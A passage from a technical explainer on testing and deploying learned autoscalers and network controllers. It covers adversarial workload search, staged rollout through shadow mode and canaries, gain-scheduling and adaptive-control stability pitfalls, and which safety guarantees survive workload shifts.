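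Retraining increased Sage's gap on ordinary traces up to fifteenfold, but on one set of difficult workloads that another method had generated for Park, it left a smaller gap than ReGuard's rules did. In *CCLab*, Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained the congestion controller Orca on adversarial conditions. This raised its use of the link under such conditions from 85% to 92%, with less than 1% change on ordinary workloads.

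ReGuard's rules do not guarantee a safe set, so they cannot replace a safety filter. They can also change the loop gain, because a rule that adds servers above a threshold makes the response steeper there. An engineer who adds such rules should repeat the margin and oscillation tests.

### What random tests and replayed traces miss

Testing on random workloads is an easy first step. For Sage, it revealed nearly two thirds of the gap that ReGuard found. For Park, it revealed almost none, because Park's failure required bursts of large jobs followed by many small ones, a sequence that random sampling seldom produces.

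Replayed traces are realistic, but they contain only sequences of events that have already happened. Bostandoost, Namyar and colleagues (2025), in *A Performance Analyzer for a Public Cloud's ML-Augmented VM Allocator*, studied a cloud system that uses predictions of processor use and lifetime to place virtual machines on servers. They ran a guided search using three days of production data and found sequences in which the risk of overloaded servers was up to four times what replay had shown. About 46% of these sequences closely matched real ones, with arrival times shifted by less than 20 minutes. When the machines were put in random order, the risk was still about 3.5 times as high as in replay, so the mix of machines mattered more than their order. The system uses supervised predictions instead of reinforcement learning, but the effects of its earlier decisions persist, as they do in an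 autoscaler's queue.

The engineer should also run the search against the comparator. ReGuard looks only for workloads on which the learned policy loses, so it cannot show that the policy is less robust overall. When Chen and colleagues attacked congestion controllers with difficult changes in bandwidth, link use fell by 7% and 12% for two learned controllers and by 17–30% for four hand-written ones. *AdvNet* (2026) found damaging conditions in 448 of 544 scenarios involving congestion controllers from the Linux kernel, and exposed a rare bug that made one controller stop sending.

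A search picks the worst of many noisy runs, so part of the measured gap may be due to chance. The engineer should rerun each workload the search finds with new random seeds before relying on that gap.

### From a pass to full deployment

If 30 independent test runs produce no violation, the chance of a violation in a similar run could still be nearly 10%, since a system with that failure rate would pass all 30 about 5% of the time. Lowering this bound to 1% takes about 300 runs without a violation. The calculation applies only to workloads drawn in the same way as the test set. Passing a worst-case search means only that the search found no serious failure within its limits and computing budget.

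Deployment should therefore proceed in stages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends tests on held-out scenarios, stress tests in simulation, replay in a detailed model of the real system, shadow mode, a small live trial called a canary, and finally full deployment. Before the live stages, an engineer can run the policy on a test cluster, where servers take real time to start. *ScaleBench* (2026) provides a common platform for comparing autoscalers inside Kubernetes, including how much computing resource each one uses.

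In shadow mode, the policy receives live observations and logs its proposals while the existing controller runs the system. This can expose missing metrics, slow decisions and proposals that the filter would reject. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested software updates for robots in shadow mode and found an average of 17 cases of policy drift per test series that isolated tests had missed.

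But shadow mode cannot reveal oscillation, because the policy's proposals never affect the queue. If the policy proposes 120 servers while the existing controller runs 100, the next backlog depends on the 100. To test the closed loop, the engineer can feed the live arrivals into a simulated queue, as in the earlier test for handing control back to the policy.

A canary runs the controller in closed loop on a small share of real traffic, which needs its own queue and servers. With 5% of the website's traffic, about 50 requests arrive per interval and five servers handle them. Random variation in Poisson arrivals is then about 14% of the average, compared with 3% at full traffic, and one server is a fifth of the capacity. A policy may behave differently at that scale, so the operator should increase the share gradually and repeat the measurements at each step.

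If the traffic cannot be split, the operator can run a switchback experiment, which alternates the two controllers in blocks of time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists switchback experiments and shadow tests among the methods used with production systems. Each block has to be long enough for the backlog left by the previous controller to clear, and the analysis should omit data collected before it clears.

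Before full deployment, the operator should practise returning to the old controller under load, because a rollback does not remove the queue that the policy has built up. Zhou, Yang and colleagues recommend testing the policy, its observations, the monitor and the backup controller together whenever any of them changes. The worst workloads from earlier searches are worth keeping as a permanent test set, to be run alongside a new search against the changed system.

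## Where learned controllers differ from classical ones

Control engineers developed stability margins, barrier functions and dwell times for controllers they could write as short equations. A neural network differs from such a controller in several ways, some of which can invalidate a guarantee. Other problems with neural networks affect classical controllers just as much, so they are no special reason to distrust a learned controller.

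### A policy that changes its own gain

Seiler and colleagues define margins for a plant and a controller that are linear and do not change over time. A policy that takes the arrival rate as an input doesn't fit this definition, because its slope can change with the load.

Suppose the website's telemetry lag is one interval and the training loads ranged from 800 to 1,100 requests per interval. At these loads the policy adds one server for every 25 excess requests, so the loop gain is 0.4. An engineer measures a gain margin of 2.5 and a delay margin of 2.4 intervals. When arrivals rise to 1,250, the same policy adds about one server for every nine excess requests. The gain rises to 1.1, above the stability limit of 1 for this lag, and swings double in less than four minutes. The measured margin was correct only for the loads in the test. The breach flag stays at 0 because 1,250 arrivals are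 still within the website's envelope of 1,300.

Classical controllers can have the same problem. An aircraft needs different control settings at different speeds, so engineers use gain scheduling: they design a linear controller for each of several operating points and interpolate between them. Shamma and Athans report in *Analysis of Gain Scheduled Control for Linear Parameter-Varying Plants* that this works in many jet engines, submarines and aircraft. But good margins at every operating point do not guarantee stability while the operating point is moving.

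The counterexample is a linear system of two variables whose coefficients vary periodically. For one choice of parameters, every deviation would decay like e^(−0.25t) if the coefficients stopped changing at any moment, but some deviations grow like e^(0.5t) while the coefficients keep changing. Each fixed system amplifies some deviations before it shrinks them, and the coefficients change at a rate that keeps the state in an amplifying phase.

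They also prove that slow changes are safe. Suppose each fixed system multiplies a deviation by at most m e^(−λt) after a time t. Deviations in the changing system then decay at a rate of at least η if its coefficients change no faster than

(λ − η)² / (4 m ln m)

With λ = 0.5, η = 0.1 per minute and m = 2, the coefficients may change by at most 0.029 per minute in each minute. With m = 1.1 they may change 13 times as fast, and with m = 1 their rate of change is unlimited. The formula limits only how fast the coefficients change, so their total range can be large.

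The autoscaler with a lag of one interval also needs no limit on how fast its gain changes. One suitable measure of the deviation is the largest of |e(t)|, |e(t−1)| and |e(t) − e(t−1)|. The next deviation is e(t) − k e(t−1), which for any gain k between 0 and 1 lies between e(t) and e(t) − e(t−1), so its size is at most this measure. The next change in the deviation has size k|e(t−1)|, which is also at most this measure. The measure therefore never grows, however quickly the policy changes its gain. If the gain stays between 0.1 and 0.9, the measure shrinks by at least a tenth every three intervals. An engineer then only has to show that the gain stays in this range at every load, for example by bounding the network's slope with interval arithmetic.

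This no longer works with a lag of two intervals. In the earlier example of switching between controllers, alternating between two gains made such a loop unstable, even though each gain was stable on its own. A single policy could also make the loop unstable if its gain depended on the load and arrivals alternated between two levels.

*Gain Scheduling* (1992) quotes a common rule of thumb, "schedule on a slow variable". The arrival rate breaks this rule because it can double within an interval. Engineers can smooth the rate before the policy reads it, but the policy then responds later to a surge. Shamma and Athans also point out that two controllers can be identical at every fixed setting and still behave differently while the setting changes, because they store different internal variables. Testing only at fixed loads is therefore not enough for a policy with memory.

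In *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (2026), a learned module sets the parameters of a controller for mechanical systems such as robot arms. The proof requires a limit on how fast the module's input changes, and it requires the parameters to stay in a set where a function V that measures the tracking error is certain to shrink. *Parameter-Dependent Control Lyapunov Functions for Stabilizing Nonlinear Parameter-Varying Systems* (2025) lets V vary with the operating conditions, and *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) learns such a V together with the controller. These methods need a model of how the plant varies.

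Engineers write a classical gain schedule and can inspect it, whereas a network's schedule is a by-product of training. Nobody has chosen or checked the network's gains for loads outside those used in training.

### Missing, extra and shifted equilibria

A queue is in equilibrium when the policy clears requests at the rate they arrive. Stability margins describe how the system behaves near an equilibrium, but a policy may have several equilibria or none.

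Suppose a policy runs 100 servers at a backlog of 500. As the backlog grows, the policy adds servers steadily until it runs 110 at 1,000, then removes them at the same rate, reaching 100 at 1,500 and 90 at 2,000. It may have learned this because long queues were rare in training. With a lag of one interval, the equilibria depend on arrivals as follows.

| Arrivals per interval | Stable equilibrium | Unstable equilibrium | Gain margin at the stable one |
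|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 | 5 |
| 1,050 | 750 | 1,250 | 5 |
| 1,090 | 950 | 1,050 | 5 |
| 1,110 | None | None | Undefined |

Once the backlog passes the unstable equilibrium, it keeps growing. With 1,000 arrivals per interval, if a burst raises the backlog to 1,600, the policy runs 98 servers when 100 are needed. The backlog grows, the policy removes more servers, and the queue passes its cap of 2,000 in about three minutes. As arrivals rise, the two equilibria move toward each other and then disappear, after which the backlog grows from any starting point. The gain margin stays at 5 until then because the policy's slope at the stable equilibrium doesn't change.

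These equilibria are easy to find for a single queue. The engineer holds arrivals constant, plots the policy's capacity against the backlog, and marks where the curve crosses the arrival rate. As in the probe for oscillation, the engineer has to keep latency and the other inputs consistent with each backlog. A crossing where capacity falls as the backlog grows is always unstable. Repeating this for every load shows how far apart the equilibria are.

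A linear rule has only one equilibrium, but it also loses that equilibrium when demand exceeds the cluster's capacity. The policy in the example fails earlier, while servers are still available, and a filter can prevent that. The website's drift condition requires 140 servers whenever the backlog is 1,200 or more, so the queue could not grow without bound in any row of the table. This condition works whether or not the policy has an equilibrium.

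### Learning during operation

A margin is also calculated for a fixed controller, but a policy that keeps learning changes. Control engineers have studied this problem since the 1950s as adaptive control, in which a controller adjusts its own parameters as it runs. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the field to autopilots for fast aircraft. An early method, the MIT rule, changed each parameter in the direction that reduced the error, much like gradient descent today. This method could become unstable, especially when the parameter adjustments lagged behind the error measurements. *Regret Analysis* (2025) notes that an experimental X-15 aircraft crashed in 1967 while using a controller that tuned its gains by rules of thumb.

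By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved that better adjustment rules were stable, but their proofs assumed that the plant model had the right structure. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues simulated a case where the structure was slightly wrong in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985). Their controller adjusted two parameters and used a simple plant model that left out the simulated plant's two fast, heavily damped modes.

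In one test, the command was constant and a small periodic disturbance affected the output. The output seemed to settle, but one parameter kept drifting until the loop became unstable. It drifted because the adjustment rule changes the parameter in proportion to the error times a measured signal. If the disturbance makes the error vary as a sin(ωt) and the signal as c sin(ωt), their product averages ac/2, which is never zero, so the parameter moves steadily in one direction. Halving the disturbance halves both a and c, which cuts the drift rate to a quarter but doesn't stop the drift. Even a constant disturbance eventually caused instability. A different mechanism caused instability much faster when the command itself oscillated at the frequency where the plant responds half a cycle late.

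In an earlier report with the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that existing adaptive algorithms could not be used with confidence in practice. The 1985 version limits this conclusion to the algorithms as published, and to plants with unmodelled dynamics. It recommends using them only where a known stable backup controller or another "safety net" can guarantee stable control, which is close to using a fallback controller.

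In a reply printed after the paper, Karl Johan Åström blamed uninformative data instead. A constant command can determine only one parameter, and the controller was adjusting two, so the parameters could drift along a line of equally good values. Åström suggested adding small test signals or switching adaptation off when the data are poor. Rohrs and colleagues agreed that richer signals can help, but warned that they must be strong at low frequencies.

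A learned autoscaler could have a similar weakness. A quiet month provides little data on how to respond to a surge, so the parameters that govern that response may drift. But reinforcement learning uses other update rules, so these simulations don't prove that it would fail in the same way. Ayesta and colleagues' theorem that experimenting can make a queue grow forever is more direct evidence. *Regret Analysis* gives a general reason for concern. Theory about online learning often assumes that inputs stay bounded, which is reasonable when the learner doesn't affect them. But a controller's past decisions affect its inputs, so the assumption has to be proved.

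Adaptive control has several remedies. *Instability analysis and improvement of robustness of adaptive control* (1984) identified five kinds of instability, including parameter drift and overly fast adaptation, and gave conditions that rule them out for a modified controller. Other researchers changed the adjustment rules in ways that Annaswamy and Fradkov compare to regularisation in machine learning. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues prove that keeping the parameters within fixed bounds makes the controller robust for linear plants with fully measured states. Fisher and colleagues prove stability and safety during adaptation without requiring informative signals, provided the unknown parameters lie in a known bounded set.

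Bounds of this kind would also work for the autoscaler with a lag of one interval. If an outer program keeps the gain between 0.1 and 0.9, then by the earlier argument deviations shrink whatever the learning algorithm does. The limits need some room for changes in the plant, since cutting the work per request by a third would raise a gain of 0.9 to 1.35. Freezing the policy is simpler but can raise costs, as it did for the Rossi autoscaler, whose cost tripled.

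### Safe and stable, but too slow

A service can satisfy every guarantee described so far and still perform poorly for its users. Suppose the website must answer 95% of each month's requests within 15 seconds. A queue that stays just below the website's cap, which allows 30-second waits, is stable and safe, but every request is answered too late. Conversely, under a steady load, the service could exceed its cap for 36 hours in a row, or 5% of a 30-day month, and still meet the target. Similarly, every bitrate Pensieve could choose was allowed, but it still did worse than random choice on some networks.

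The current backlog doesn't show whether a service is meeting a monthly target, so the target can't define a safe set until the operator adds the remaining budget of slow requests to the state. At 1,000 requests per interval, a month has 172.8 million requests, of which 8.64 million may be slow. Each slow request lowers the budget by one, and the safe set consists of the states where the budget is not negative. But once the budget reaches zero, every later request that month must be fast. A filter can guarantee that only if it always has enough capacity for the workload envelope, so it still has to enforce a hard limit on the backlog.

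Training usually treats the service target as one term in the reward. Khilji and colleagues call this a category error, because the system must meet the target, but a weighted reward lets the policy trade it against cost. They suggest constrained Markov decision processes, in which the policy maximises its reward subject to a limit on another quantity, such as the expected number of slow requests. Because the limit applies to the expected number, the actual number can still exceed it in some months.

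A hand-written autoscaler can also be stable but slow, since stability margins do not ensure good service. The problem matters more for a learned policy because people usually choose one to get better service. The stability guarantee can also reduce performance, as it did for the certified network of Junnarkar and colleagues.

### Guarantees that lapse when demand is highest

A filter's guarantee depends on the workload envelope, and the largest surges exceed it. The policy is also least reliable then, because its training data contain few such surges. A small overall breach rate can hide this. A rate of 0.1% over a month is 173 intervals, or 43 minutes. These breaches would probably do little harm if they were scattered over the month, but they may all come from one surge.

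The filter still limits the damage during a breach. Suppose it can change capacity at once, orders every server when it cannot meet its requirements, and has at least enough capacity for the envelope. Each request above the envelope then adds at most one to the backlog, so

backlog ≤ cap + total arrivals above the envelope since the first breach

For the smaller service, with a cap of 1,000 and an envelope of 500, three intervals with 700 arrivals each can raise the backlog to at most 1,600. This bound holds under any policy because the filter overrides the policy. If arrivals then fall back to 500, full capacity removes 50 requests per interval, and the queue is under its cap again within 12 intervals. The operator can calculate the bound from the breach log if the log records retries as arrivals.

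Classical guarantees have similar limits. For example, the proofs of Fisher and colleagues don't apply to parameters outside the known set. But the envelope has a breach flag, whereas the logs contain no direct sign that the policy has moved to a steeper part of its response and lost its margin.

### The case against a sharp distinction

Learned and classical controllers may differ less than they seem to, because a classical controller can be optimal and still have almost no stability margin. The standard example is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator, which estimates the plant's state from noisy measurements and chooses the actions that minimise a weighted sum of squared deviations and control effort. If it could measure the whole state, it would be guaranteed to have a phase margin of at least 60° and to tolerate large changes in gain. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle,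 1978) shows that no margins are guaranteed when the regulator must estimate the state.

Doyle's counterexample has a plant with two state variables, a penalty q on deviations and a noise level σ. The loop can be stable only if its gain increases by a factor smaller than

1 + 1/(df), where d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q)

An increase of 5.6% makes it unstable when q = σ = 1, and 0.01% is enough when q = σ = 10,000. The controller is optimal in both cases if the model is exact. Doyle concluded that designers have to test the margins of each design, which is equally good advice for a learned policy. However, a linear controller's margin, once calculated, applies at every backlog and load for which the plant stays linear, whereas a network's margin applies only near the points where it was measured.

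A filter that checks only the executed action doesn't depend on how the controller chose it. The filter of Fisher and colleagues, for instance, accepts any bounded command. The safety guarantees of such filters therefore hold even if the controller's gains change, it has no equilibrium, or it learns online. This independence ends if the filter relies on learned parts, such as a forecast in place of the envelope, or if the policy can affect arrivals by causing retries.

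The distinction therefore matters for margins and oscillation analysis but matters little for filters. An operator who can't measure a policy's slope across all loads should rely on the filter for safety and treat any measured margin as valid only near the conditions tested.

### Which guarantees survive a shift

The table lists the conditions each guarantee requires under four kinds of workload shift: more arrivals, burstier arrivals, a change in the plant's gain or lag, and queues that the policy itself has made longer than any in training. Here κ is the guaranteed ratio of actual to ordered service.

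| Guarantee | More arrivals | Burstier arrivals | Changed gain or lag | Unfamiliar queue lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured stability margin | Holds if the policy's slope stays the same and servers remain to add | Holds for swings too small to change the slope | Holds within the margin | Lost |
| Matrix certificate | Holds if it covers the new equilibrium | Holds while the backlog stays in the certified range | Holds within the certified uncertainty | Holds up to the certified backlog |
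| Backlog cap from a filter | Holds within the envelope and capacity | Holds within the envelope and capacity | Holds if κ and the assumed lag are still right | Holds from any start below the cap |
| Finite average backlog from the drift condition | Holds if capacity exceeds the envelope plus the recovery margin | Holds within the envelope | Holds if κ and the assumed lag are still right | Holds at any length |
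| Backlog cap from a fallback controller | Holds within the envelope | Holds within the envelope | Holds if the fallback's plant model is still right | Holds if the switch comes in a recoverable state |
| Fixed conformal margin | Lost until recalibration, unless the forecast errors keep the same distribution | Lost until recalibration | Lost until recalibration if it covers service errors | Holds if calibration included such queues |
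| Long-run miss rate of an adaptive conformal margin | Holds, but does not cap the backlog | Holds, but does not cap the backlog | Holds, but does not cap the backlog | Holds, but does not cap the backlog |
| Monthly service target | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |
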